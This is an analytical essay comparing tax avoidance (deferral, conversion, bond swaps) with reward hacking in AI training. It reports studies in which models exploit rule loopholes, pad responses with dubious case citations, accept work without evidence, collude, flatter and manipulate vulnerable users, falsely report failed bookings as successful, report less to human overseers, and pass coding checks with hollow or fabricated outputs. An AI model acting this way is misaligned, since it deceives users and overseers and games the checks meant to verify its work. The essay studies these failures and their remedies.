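The loss of answer lines accounts for the whole fall in accuracy. Accuracy among answered questions rose, but this figure is based on only about 35 responses and fell on a smaller test set, so it is weak evidence of whether the model kept its legal ability.

Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, but they acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the length limit may have cut off the answer line, which came last. Responses could be no longer than 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the reward kept increasing up to about 308 words, which is more than the limit allows. In the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would show which explanation is right.

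They also prove that never answering is an optimal policy under this kind of reward, assuming that the three features don't depend on whether the response includes an answer. Under that assumption, a long response scores the same with or without an answer. The proof therefore shows that the reward gives the model no reason to answer, but not that the model gains anything by abstaining, except in comparison with short answers. The word limit seems the more likely cause.

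Abstention doesn't fully fit conversion either, because the answer the user wanted disappeared. The citations are a closer match. A reward that counts citations is the same for an invented case as for a real one, so a model can earn it with text that only looks like a citation.

The researchers found 12 case names in the trained model's responses to 84 test questions. All 12 passed an automatic plausibility check, which required little more than two party names of at least three letters each. One name, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times. Others may be garbled or shortened versions of real cases, so we can't tell from the experiment how many the model invented.

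Sahoo and Shenk recommend counting only citations that appear in a case-law database. Like replacing the four factors with public trading, this bases the category on something that is harder to acquire by relabelling.

### Loopholes in simulated rules

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether reward training leads models to exploit the rules people live under. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations as they stood before certain known loopholes were closed. Another 20 are invented systems with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those systems into fantasy worlds.

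In each one, a language model reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes a plan to score as highly as possible. Nobody asks it to look for loopholes. A second model identifies the actions in the plan and the score they would earn. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system patches the rules, and the first model has to find another way to score. A standard run has ten rounds with six plans each.

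The airline environment includes a familiar conversion. Suppose a flight to a hub costs 300, but a ticket through the hub to a smaller city costs 200. A traveller going to the hub can buy the cheaper ticket and leave the airport there. The journey is the same, but it falls into a cheaper category. The trained model proposed this, and also advised taking only carry-on luggage and keeping frequent-flyer accounts separate from such bookings. Its plan exploited nine of the ten weaknesses that real amendments had addressed.

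Across the 32 real regulations, the trained model's plans matched 61 percent of the historical amendments, and 91 percent of the loopholes it found matched at least one amendment. A judging model identified the matches and agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled cases.

Training contributed less than these figures suggest. When Liu and colleagues drew the same number of plans from the model without training it, those plans matched 54 percent of the amendments. These loopholes are also public knowledge, so the model could have remembered some of them. In the fantasy worlds, where memory is less useful, the trained model found 52 percent of the planted loopholes and the untrained one found 61 percent.

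A model trained only on the real regulations found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the invented systems, which is better evidence that training taught something general. That figure is for the best of several saved versions, so it somewhat overstates the difference.

The patches worked much like narrow tax reforms. Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five environments. Scores mostly peaked early, so the patches made exploitation less profitable, but the model kept finding new loopholes. Later plans often used the old mechanism in a form that fitted the wording of the patches. In the drug patent environment, this process produced 64 loopholes and 58 accumulated constraints. One later patch targeted a form of conversion by capping the total protection a company could get from new formulations and chemical salts of the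 same drug.

Larger penalties didn't help much either. Multiplying every penalty by up to 20 delayed the first successful loophole, but the model still found most of the historical ones.

At least one environment, labelled BEPS, concerns tax. BEPS usually stands for base erosion and profit shifting, in which multinational companies report their profits in places that tax them lightly. The trained model matched 80 percent of the amendments in this environment, and between 60 and 100 percent under 13 other training settings. But profit shifting mainly moves income between companies in different countries, so this result is more relevant to arbitrage between parties than to conversion.

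### Written categories and learned ones

Conversion looks like the closest of the three parallels because it requires only two options that are alike in what the designer cares about but differ in something the rule scores. The parallel with deferral needed several qualifications, since an agent earns no interest by delaying a penalty and its designer chooses the horizon. Arbitrage between parties doesn't apply to the many training runs that have a single agent.

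The theorem on unhackable rewards supports this view, although the paper that proves it doesn't discuss conversion. When the two rewards have different contours (sets of policies with equal return), a policy can move along a contour of the true reward so that its proxy return rises and its true return stays the same. This is conversion. If the move also lowers true return slightly, the result is a reversal. So over the set of all policies, every hackable proxy allows conversion in this sense, except one that ranks all policies in exactly the reverse order of the true reward.

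This is a broad sense of relabelling, however. A firm that passed the four-factor test carried on much the same business as before, but two policies with the same true return may involve very different behaviour.

A larger difference is that tax categories are written down. In 1969 Congress gave the Treasury the power to define the line between debt and shares, and the Treasury proposed regulations 11 years later. While it was still revising them and delaying their start, investment bankers, working only from the text, devised a security that the regulations would have classed as debt, although no court would have done so under the earlier law. The Treasury withdrew the regulations before they took effect.

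An agent trained on a learned reward, such as a model that predicts human ratings, has no written rules to read. It gets scores only for what it tries, so training can reinforce a higher-scoring form only if the agent sometimes produces it. In Google's run, the model already failed to mention 11.2 percent of its shortcuts at the start, and the legal model already cited a case occasionally.

A learned or numerical reward, however, often has no sharp threshold. A business that dropped one corporate feature but still had too many saved no tax, whereas the legal model earned slightly more for each additional word, up to the cap. Training could therefore lead it gradually toward long responses even if it had never produced one at the cap.

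The contrast weakens when a model can read the rules. In SocioHack, the model had access to the regulations, the patches and the scoring criteria, much like a tax adviser, and only the workings of the simulation were hidden. Tax advisers don't always have a written rule to work from. For most of the history of the U.S. income tax, they have had to infer the boundary between debt and shares from several hundred inconsistent court decisions. The legal model, by comparison, received about 15,000 scores in a little over four hours.

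## Arbitrage between parties: the bond swap and rewards for several agents

Suppose a taxpayer with a 40 percent tax rate pays 10 of interest to a lender that owes no tax, such as a pension fund. The deduction saves the borrower 4 and the lender owes nothing, so together they save 4. If the lender also had a 40 percent rate, it would owe 4 on the interest and the saving would disappear. The joint saving is the interest multiplied by the gap between the two rates.

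The borrower also has to keep the borrowed money out of fully taxed investments. An ordinary bond that pays 10 would bring a tax of 4, which cancels the saving from the deduction. Stiglitz calculates that people with high tax rates should own the assets that yield lightly taxed capital gains, and borrow from people with low tax rates to buy them.

Samuelson saw the same opportunity in bonds. *Nonlinear Taxation, Tax Arbitrage and Equilibrium Asset Prices* (Basak and Croitoru, 1999) quotes his 1964 remark that such a swap is a "purchase by the rich of the low tax base of the poor", at the government's expense.

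For example, a poor investor who pays no tax owns a discount bond, which pays no interest but repays 110 in a year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, it is worth 100 to this investor. A rich investor owns ordinary bonds worth 102 that pay 10 percent, and pays 50 percent tax on interest but only 20 percent on capital gains. They swap bonds. The table shows what each has at the end of the year.

| | No swap | Swap |
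|---|---|---|
| Rich investor, before tax | 112.20 | 110.00 |
| Rich investor, after tax | 107.10 | 108.40 |
| Poor investor | 110.00 | 112.20 |
| Treasury | 5.10 | 1.60 |

The swap costs the rich investor 2.20 before tax but leaves them 1.30 better off after tax, a strict reversal. The poor investor gains 2.20, and the Treasury loses the 3.50 that the two investors gain. The swap doesn't change the investors' combined wealth before tax, so as a pair they would be indifferent to it without the tax and prefer it only because of the tax.

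Families can do this without a market. Stiglitz calculates that under 1983 law a married couple with four children could save at most $90,700 by setting up eight trusts. They needed an income of at least $745,400 to save that much, and their average tax rate fell from 47.9 to 35.7 percent. The saving was limited because income shifted to a child uses up the child's low brackets.

### When no price will do

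When investors can borrow and sell short without restriction, differing tax rates can leave a market with no stable price. Suppose ordinary bonds pay 10 percent and tax-exempt bonds pay 7 percent. An investor with a 40 percent tax rate can borrow at 10 percent, which costs 6 percent after the deduction, and buy exempt bonds for a profit of 1 percent. An investor with a 20 percent rate can instead sell exempt bonds short at a cost of 7 percent and buy ordinary bonds that pay 8 percent after tax. This investor also makes 1 percent, and the Treasury pays for both profits.

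An exempt yield of 8 percent would stop the second investor but double the first one's profit. A yield of 6 percent would do the reverse. No yield stops both. Neither investor needs any money of their own, so each wants to trade without limit.

According to Basak and Croitoru, Schaefer (1982) did early work on this problem, studying a single period without uncertainty, mostly through numerical examples. He found that when investors are in different tax brackets, a market can reach equilibrium only if it is imperfect or the tax rules meet neutrality conditions that real ones do not. He assumed a ban on short selling, but pointed out that taxing owned and short-sold securities differently would also allow equilibrium.

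Dammon and Green (1987), in *Tax Arbitrage and the Existence of Equilibrium Prices for Financial Assets*, worked out when prices exist without a ban. Investors' tax schedules must contain some combination of marginal rates that rules out unlimited gains. Prices that allow no tax arbitrage then exist, and so do equilibrium prices.

For example, suppose both investors face tax rates that rise from 20 to 30 to 40 percent with income. As they trade, the first investor deducts more interest and drops into a lower bracket, while the second receives more interest and moves into a higher one. Once both face 30 percent, neither gains from further trading if the exempt yield is 7 percent. But if the second investor is a pension fund that never pays tax, and the first saves 40 percent of every deduction, however large, trading never brings their rates together.

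According to Basak and Croitoru, Jones and Milne (1992) showed that equilibrium can also exist if the government cannot pay unlimited rebates and investors know this.

### Traders who jointly minimize tax

Two securities with the same risk can have different prices without either being a bargain. *Arbitrage and Martingales with Taxation* (Ross, 1987) shows that in a market without arbitrage, income streams under different tax rules must have different shadow prices, the values investors implicitly place on them.

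Basak and Croitoru study the effects of such price differences. In their model, two traders can hold two securities with the same risk but different taxes on their dividends. For any given division of risk between them, their trades minimize the total tax they pay, though neither trader necessarily minimizes their own tax.

In a simplified example, securities S and P each pay 10 a year, and the law taxes only the income from S. Trader A's tax rate is 40 percent, trader B's is 10 percent, and neither can sell short. If each holds half of both securities, A pays 2 in tax and B pays 0.5. If A holds all of P and B holds all of S, the total tax falls from 2.5 to 1. B could avoid this tax by holding P, but both traders prefer the split if S is cheap enough to earn its owner an extra 2 a year compared with P. B then gains 2 and pays 1, while A gives up 2 to avoid a tax of 4.

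A is in effect paying B to hold the taxed security, and Basak and Croitoru call the price difference a "fee" between the traders. One trader's gain from the fee is the other's loss, so the pair can gain jointly only by reducing their combined tax. The traders need no agreement, since each responds to prices. The result assumes that an equilibrium exists, and the model leaves out taxes on capital gains.

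### What a reward counterpart needs

None of this tax research discusses AI training, so the counterpart there is an inference. It requires several rewarded parties, reward functions that score the same thing differently, and a way to pass benefits between the parties, none of which exist when a single agent has one reward.

Suppose one coding agent loses 4 points for every risky command it runs, while a second agent's reward ignores such commands. If the first agent asks the second to run a risky command, their combined score is 4 points higher than if the first had run it, although the same command runs on the same computer. The second agent needs something in return, such as credit for a finished task. The first agent corresponds to the borrower taxed at 40 percent, and the second to the untaxed lender.

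Tax arbitrage depends on a difference in how the rules treat the parties, but agents can also gain at the designer's expense when their rewards are identical. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines collusion by comparison with a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Agents collude if they sustain payoffs above their equilibrium level while a third party's welfare falls below its own equilibrium level. Two sellers with identical rewards are colluding if they keep prices high by threatening to punish any price cut.

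### Contracts between learning agents

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let learning agents sign contracts that transfer reward between them. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, the contract changes their rewards automatically, so no agent can break it.

Their simplest example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two agents gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting is better for each agent whatever the other does, so both end up with −2. Under a contract that transfers 1.5 from a defector to the other agent, both get −1.5 if only one defects. Cooperating is now better for each agent whatever the other does, so both end up with −1.

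The transfer is not arbitrage, because the payer loses exactly what the recipient gains, whereas each 10 of deductible interest costs a 40 percent taxpayer only 6. The agents' total reward rises because they behave differently. Whether that is good depends on what the designer wants. The same kind of contract could help two competing sellers collude to keep prices high.

One experiment comes closer to arbitrage. In Emergency Merge, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars as they approach a merge. The ambulance loses 100 points for every step it takes to get through, while each car loses only 1. The ambulance can offer a contract that pays each car according to how far behind the ambulance it is when the ambulance merges, and charges cars that are ahead. The agents learned to use these contracts and earned far more in total than agents trained separately.

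This experiment meets all three conditions for a counterpart. The party that loses 100 points for delay shifts it to parties that lose 1, and they share the gain through a payment. But the designers chose the weights to reflect a real difference in urgency, so the trade serves their goal. If they had cared equally about every vehicle's delay and set the weights by mistake, the same trade could have exploited the reward. A tax swap is an exploit for a similar reason, since an interest payment is worth the same whoever receives it.

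Christoffersen and colleagues also prove that with a rich enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats maximizes the agents' total reward. The proof requires all agents to see the full state of the environment and only one of them to propose contracts. With two or more proposers, an agent may act to improve its bargaining position, and the total can fall short of the maximum. But a sole proposer keeps the whole gain, because the others will accept any contract that leaves them no worse off.

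In tests with 2, 4 and 8 agents, contracts led to full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. More complex environments needed a training method that first exposed agents to random contracts so they could learn the value of each contract.

Language models can make such deals without special training. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six models play four games in which selfish choices make everyone worse off. In the contract version, each player proposed a set of payments, and then they voted on the proposals. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 100 means everyone cooperates, the average payoff was 7 without contracts and 80 with them. Playing the games repeatedly raised it to 59, and letting a mediator choose for the players raised it to 70. One version of Gemini averaged 114 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, so the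 payments also shifted gains between players.

Tewolde and colleagues cite economic theory on these side payments. In one of their examples, the first player earns 1 from one action and nothing from another, but the second action earns the other player 10. If the other player promises to pay 5 for the second action, the first player chooses it, and both end up with 5. But Jackson and Wilkie (2005) showed that such promises fail to bring about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each player can commit to payments unilaterally. Later economists had players build up the payments in steps, or required everyone to accept a contract first. Like the contracts between learning agents, these payments add up to zero, so they allow trade and possibly collusion but do not create arbitrage by themselves.

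*Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023) describes another design, similar to a stock market, in which agents can acquire shares in each other's rewards. An agent that owns part of another's reward has a reason to help it earn more. The agents became more cooperative, and in a larger environment they took on different roles and divided up subtasks. Trading shares brings the agents' interests closer together, whereas the parties to the bond swap profit from a difference that remains between them.

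### Collusion that needs no transfer

Agents can also violate their instructions together without paying each other. In *PROVE* (2026), language-model agents have to decide whether to accept work as successful, and should not do so without evidence. Accepting good work earns 1 point and rejecting it costs 1. Rejecting bad work earns 1, and accepting it costs 1 plus an extra penalty λ. If the work is good with probability p, accepting without evidence is the better choice when

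2p > (1 − p)(2 + λ)

The underlying model succeeds 87 percent of the time, so the extra penalty would have to exceed about 11 to make rejection worthwhile. By the same formula, a model that succeeds 95 percent of the time would need a penalty above 36. More competent agents gain more by skipping the check.

The agents learned this during their interactions. Among Qwen3.6 agents that were rejecting work, 63.8 percent accepted it the next time after writing a private reflection that relaxed the rule, compared with 11.4 percent after a reflection that did not. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2 percent and zero.

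*PROVE* treats this as collusion, but it fits the definition above poorly. Accepting without evidence is each agent's best choice individually, so the agents are not holding their payoffs above a Nash equilibrium. The behavior looks more like an ordinary reversal caused by too small a penalty. The agents also pass nothing to each other, so there is no arbitrage.

Agents can keep colluding out of habit. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports that language-model agents continued to collude after the researchers removed the incentive. Replacing one member of a pair ended the pair's collusion, but the remaining agent kept behaving as before. Wiping the agents' memory stopped the collusion in all three models tested, but removing only one part of the memory failed to stop it in 8 of 9 cases. A bond swap is easier to stop in theory, because it saves no tax once the two tax rates are equal.

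Whether agents collude also depends on how they learn. In earlier experiments by Calvano and colleagues, sellers trained with Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, learned to collude on prices. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove that a broad class of other learning agents cannot do so in such markets. These agents learn to almost never choose an option if another would do better whatever their rivals do. Once those options are ruled out, the agents also rule out any others that have become inferior in the same way. A designer might prevent collusion by changing how agents learn, but arbitrage would remain profitable for any agent able to find it, because it depends on a difference in the rules.

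### Users who are easier to please

A single model can also face many people who judge the same behaviour differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs. Some users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and rewarded it for encouraging these urges, while the rest did not.

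Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them from their background information. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not change.

A model can earn more reward if it can tell which users are vulnerable. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouragement earns 1 point with them and loses 1 point with everyone else, while good advice does the opposite. A model that cannot tell users apart averages 0.96 by giving everyone good advice and −0.96 by encouraging everyone. A model that can tell them apart averages 1 by encouraging vulnerable users and giving everyone else good advice. The gain is small because vulnerable users are rare, but training can still produce a model that exploits it.

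The model here resembles a taxpayer who reports honestly to a careful inspector and aggressively to a careless one. This is neither arbitrage between parties nor collusion, because the model cannot move a conversation from a strict user to a lenient one, and the users do not share the proceeds.

Williams and colleagues found it hard to train the behaviour away. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in a ticket-booking task it led to subtler manipulation. The chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, whereas without the filter it had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

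Paid annotators offer some protection because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Hiding users' identities would similarly stop the model from targeting vulnerable users, but it would also remove the information needed for legitimate personalization.

### One tax rate and one team reward

As Stiglitz notes, one marginal rate for everyone would end tax avoidance based on borrowing. That rate would also have to apply to pension funds and other tax-exempt institutions.

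A flat rate above an exemption would not be enough, since people below the exemption have a marginal rate of zero. Suppose the exemption is 10,000 and the rate is 30 percent. The government could instead tax all income at 30 percent and pay everyone 3,000. Someone who earns 50,000 would owe 12,000 under either system, but everyone would have the same marginal rate under the second. The government would, however, have to fund the 3,000 payment to people with little or no income and give up higher rates for the rich.

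Even if all taxpayers faced equal rates, they could still gain from some trades with each other by changing when they deduct their losses. Stiglitz notes that, much as in the loan swaps described earlier, two investors whose similar securities have fallen in price can swap them on December 31 and deduct the losses that year.

The closest equivalent in AI training is a shared reward, which gives every agent the team's total. One of the two imaginary coding agents can then no longer raise the team's score by handing a risky command to the other, as long as the penalty applies whichever agent runs it. The team may still exploit a flaw in the shared reward, just as taxpayers with equal rates can still exploit timing.

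A shared reward can also weaken individual incentives. In one of the games that Christoffersen and colleagues use, every unit an agent invests produces 1.2 units, which the whole group divides equally. With four agents, the investor gets back only 0.3 and loses 0.7, so it is better off investing nothing. Giving each agent the team's total reward solves this problem, because an investment then raises everyone's reward by 0.2. But it also makes each agent's own effect on the reward harder to learn. If nine agents contribute independently and their contributions vary equally, each accounts for only one-ninth of the variation in the team's score.

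Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a team of two agents that solved mathematics problems. One agent planned and the other carried out the reasoning, and both learned from a single reward for the final answer. During training, the reasoning agent stopped contributing, often copying or summarizing the planner's work or leaving its own turn blank. The team's score on a standard test fell from 75.0 before training to 74.4 after it.

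Along with the shared reward, the training formula contributed to the laziness by dividing each conversation's learning signal by its number of turns. When a two-turn and a four-turn conversation both reached the right answer, each turn of the shorter one tended to get more weight, so training favoured conversations in which the agents did less together. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it.

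Zhang and colleagues then gave credit to individual steps according to how much they influenced the next one. They also rewarded the reasoning agent for starting again when its earlier work had misled it. With the full method, the score rose to 78.4. A more direct approach would compare the team's result with the result if one agent had acted differently. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) says this is desirable for preventing free-riding, but straightforward versions require too much computation for long texts. Individual credit also gives agents different rewards again, which could make arbitrage possible if they can pass work or credit to each other.

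Shared rewards do not always make agents lazy. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained teams of a chief executive agent and the specialists it hired, up to nine agents in all. All received the same reward, with no attempt to measure individual contributions. Over training, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent across several team sizes. The share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10 percent to nearly 60 percent.

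The agents in both studies shared one set of model weights, so weight sharing cannot explain the difference. Deadlines may explain part of it. Zarov and colleagues stopped each run after a fixed time and counted only the reward earned by then, so a team with idle members could get less done. The benefit of teamwork was modest, however, with the largest teams scoring on average 3.6 percentage points higher than a single agent. A single agent allowed to generate as much text achieved about four-fifths of that gain but took about three times as long.

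The shared reward also did not make the agents generally cooperative. When Zarov and colleagues placed them in a game with individual payoffs and no punishment, contributions to a common fund peaked at 81 percent halfway through training, fell to 31 percent, and then recovered to about half. With punishment, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent.

In tests involving a takeover and a cyberattack, the teams' agents also became less likely to report the problem to human overseers as training went on, though they almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves. In a third test, about a falsified safety report, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded reports to people outside the team, but their experiments do not isolate the cause.

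## The four-way Goodhart list tried on tax avoidance

Deferral, conversion and arbitrage between parties are names for what a taxpayer does to pay less. AI safety researchers often use a list that sorts failures by cause instead. The list is named after Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that statistical patterns tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. It describes four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates all four with height and basketball.

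In a regressional failure, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so anyone who picks the highest scores also picks lucky errors. If skill and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a player who scores 4 points above average has an expected skill only 2 points above average. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably be worse than the best player who is 6 feet 3 inches tall.

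An extremal failure occurs when selection reaches a range where the usual relationship no longer holds. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. The failure may come from a formula that was too simple or from a real change in the relationship. A wind gauge, for instance, may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

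In a causal failure, changing the proxy does not change the goal. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but practising basketball doesn't make anyone taller. We can still use basketball skill to select tall people, since good players are taller than average. The simplest case is metric manipulation, where someone changes only the measure, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching any better.

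An adversarial failure involves someone with different aims. If scouts choose players by height, players may lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant include incentives that backfire in this category and call them cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story from colonial India. In the story, British officials paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it.

The first three kinds describe how the relationship between a metric and a goal breaks, while the fourth, adversarial, describes who breaks it. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* raises this as a possible flaw and also objects that "adversarial" is too broad. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the kinds overlap. In their scheme, an agent can cause any of the other three failures, and the usual cobra effect is a causal failure through metric manipulation. Changing grades is a causal failure if the teacher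 who does it sets the policy, and an adversarial one if the teacher is subject to it.

### Sorting the tax cases

Manheim and Garrabrant do not classify tax avoidance, so the sorting here is inferred from their definitions. Nearly every case is adversarial, because taxpayers with their own aims are responding to a rule set by the legislature. That label therefore doesn't distinguish one scheme from another, so it is more useful to ask which of the other three kinds applies.

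Regressional Goodhart hardly applies to base mismatches. An investor who borrows to buy gold can read both tax rates in the law and calculate the profit in advance, so there is no noise to select. Noise matters where officials have to estimate something, as when a city taxes houses on valuations with random errors. Buyers who compare houses by after-tax cost will then tend to choose ones the city undervalued. More accurate valuations would fix that but would not affect the gold scheme, since the price of gold is already public.

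The boat that circled the lagoon is a better example of an extremal case than Knetsch. The game's score was a reasonable guide to how well human players raced, but it failed when an agent found a way to score more than they did. Knetsch borrowed a lot, but his scheme did not depend on its size. At the same tax rate, the first $100 he borrowed paid off just as the last $100 did.

Relabelling is the best fit for the causal kind. A firm that dropped a corporate feature on paper changed its tax category but not its business, which is metric manipulation. It did so for its own benefit, so the case is both causal and adversarial, like the usual cobra effect. The match is imperfect because the agent in Manheim and Garrabrant's model changes something that the regulator had not observed or had assumed to be constant, whereas legislatures often create favoured tax categories deliberately.

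The hedged share is also partly a case of causal Goodhart. Owners normally turn shares into cash by selling them, so a sale is a reasonable sign that they have cashed in a gain. Hedging lets them get the cash without the sale. But none of the four kinds explains the value of delay. An executive who defers pay for a few years may report every dollar of it correctly, with no noise, no extreme value and no false label.

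The bond swap fits the list worst. Both investors may report their income accurately and pay exactly the tax they owe, yet the Treasury loses money because their rates differ. Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model has one goal and one measure. They say that several measures behave similarly, but they do not work out that case.

### Routes and causes

The three routes therefore don't correspond one-to-one with the four kinds. Conversion and the hedged share are both causal, but the hedged share is a form of deferral. The executive's delayed pay is also deferral, yet it fits only the adversarial kind, and only in the broad sense that the executive is an adversary.

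Classifying exploits by route shows what each one needs, which suggests how to fix it. Deferral needs a tax or penalty that shrinks with delay, conversion needs two labels for the same thing, and cross-party arbitrage needs a partner with a different rate. The Goodhart list classes all three as adversarial, but a legislature can't use that label to decide whether to charge interest on late tax or equalize rates.

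Sorting failures by cause can separate problems that look alike. When Sahoo and Shenk's legal model learned to write longer answers with more citations, it may have failed in two ways. One would be causal, because adding a citation does not make an answer correct. The other would be extremal, because extra length may have done harm mainly when it pushed the answer line past the length limit. In that case, raising the limit would fix the extremal failure but not the causal one.

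The remedies in *Goodhart Taxonomy* also differ by cause. If a failure is only regressional, the option with the highest score is still the best choice. For an extremal failure, the post recommends choosing an option with a high score but not the highest. For a causal failure, it recommends choosing among existing options instead of changing them. Keeping the measure secret may help against adversaries who are not superintelligent. Few of these remedies suit taxes, since a legislature can't keep its tax law secret or expect people to stop short of the lowest bill.

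Researchers also disagree about the labels. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a reward model, which predicts human ratings, favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting answers by the model's score then yields longer answers that are no better. The paper calls this failure causal and treats causal failures as a generalization of regressional ones. But a failure that occurs under selection alone is not causal by the test in *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

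### Heavy tails and hard selection

In some mathematical results, the proxy is M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error, and strong optimization means keeping only the options with a very high M. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarizes these results as showing that whether such optimization helps, does nothing or does harm depends mainly on how heavy the error's tail is compared with the goal's.

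A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls slowly as the values grow. Suppose the chance that the goal exceeds x is e⁻ˣ, and the chance that the error does is 1/x². The error is then about 220 times as likely as the goal to exceed 10, and about 1.2 million times as likely to exceed 20, so an option with an extremely high score almost certainly has a huge error. If the goal has the heavier tail, high scores mostly reflect real quality, and selecting harder for high scores keeps helping.

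El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved early results of this kind, mostly for errors that are independent of the goal. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, further selection eventually stops raising the expected goal. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. For such cases, they suggest a rough rule that selecting fewer than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive when the overall correlation is 0.9, and that selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

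If the error is independent of the goal, a better option is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one, so even very hard selection does no worse on average than a random choice. It can still lose the gains from moderate selection.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study that case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the correlation between score and goal falls to zero among top scores, but the goal keeps rising as selection gets harder. They call this benign. In their harmful example, the error has a heavy tail and the largest errors occur where the goal is smallest, so harder selection drives the goal toward its minimum of zero.

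In that example, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Raising the threshold tenfold can reduce the expected goal about a hundredfold with one tail and a thousandfold with a lighter one, because with a lighter tail a very large error is plausible only if the goal is even closer to zero. So a heavier tail is not always worse when the error and the goal are related.

Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't know in advance which case applies, because they would need a mathematical description of the true goal. They still consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since a proxy leaves out many things people care about. This default is a conjecture, because the theorems assume particular distributions and do not show which ones describe real AI systems.

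These results have no clear counterpart in tax. They describe the highest-scoring options among random draws, whereas a taxpayer with a good adviser designs a plan to fit the law. The law fixes the tax on each plan, so the gap between a plan's value before and after tax has a tail only if we assume a distribution of plans, and that distribution would change whenever the law did. A tax office that audits the returns with the highest predicted underpayment does select on a noisy score, but it is mostly looking for evasion rather than avoidance.

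### How researchers classify agent runs

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 1,860 command-line tasks with automatic checks. They confirmed that agents could pass 331 of them without solving the task as intended, and collected 3,632 runs in which three models did so. The most common exploit, found in 2,243 runs, was a hollow implementation, a program that passes the tests but contains no real logic. Agents fabricated the expected output in 1,071 runs and read the checker's code or the answers in 529.

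The 11 categories overlap, and runs have nearly 1.8 labels on average. The researchers told the agents to look for ways around the checks, so the counts show how the checks can fail but don't measure how often models cheat unprompted.

Sorting exploits by route helps show which ones are hard to detect. The researchers had another model rate how suspicious each run looked, then rewrote the agents' reasoning to remove explicit mentions of hacking. Detection fell most for the exploits that most resemble honest work: trivially simple methods that happened to pass, and solutions that followed the letter of the task but not its intent.

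Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, assign some of these categories to the Goodhart kinds. They classify hollow implementations and fabricated outputs as extremal, reading the checker's code as adversarial, and loopholes in the instructions as causal. They do not test this mapping, and they leave labelling individual runs to future work.

The extremal label for hollow implementations is doubtful because a hollow program gets the same passing score as a working one, and that score is not extreme. Working code normally causes a pass, but here the agent gets the pass without it, which looks causal by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. Belenky and colleagues blur the distinction by illustrating both extremal and causal Goodhart with tests that pass without showing that the code works.

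Dharna and colleagues instead separate flawed rewards from flawed environments. In one experiment with the video game StarCraft II, the reward was flawed because agents earned points for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some units' shields grow back, so the agents waited for them to recover and attacked again rather than finishing the units off.

In another experiment, the agents left the area where they controlled their units, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. Dharna and colleagues call this a flaw in the environment because the researchers fixed it by changing the boundary. If the researchers had penalized the handover instead, they would have called it a flaw in the reward. The hedged share is ambiguous in the same way. A legislature could count the hedge as a sale, which changes the measure, or ban such hedges, which changes the available options.

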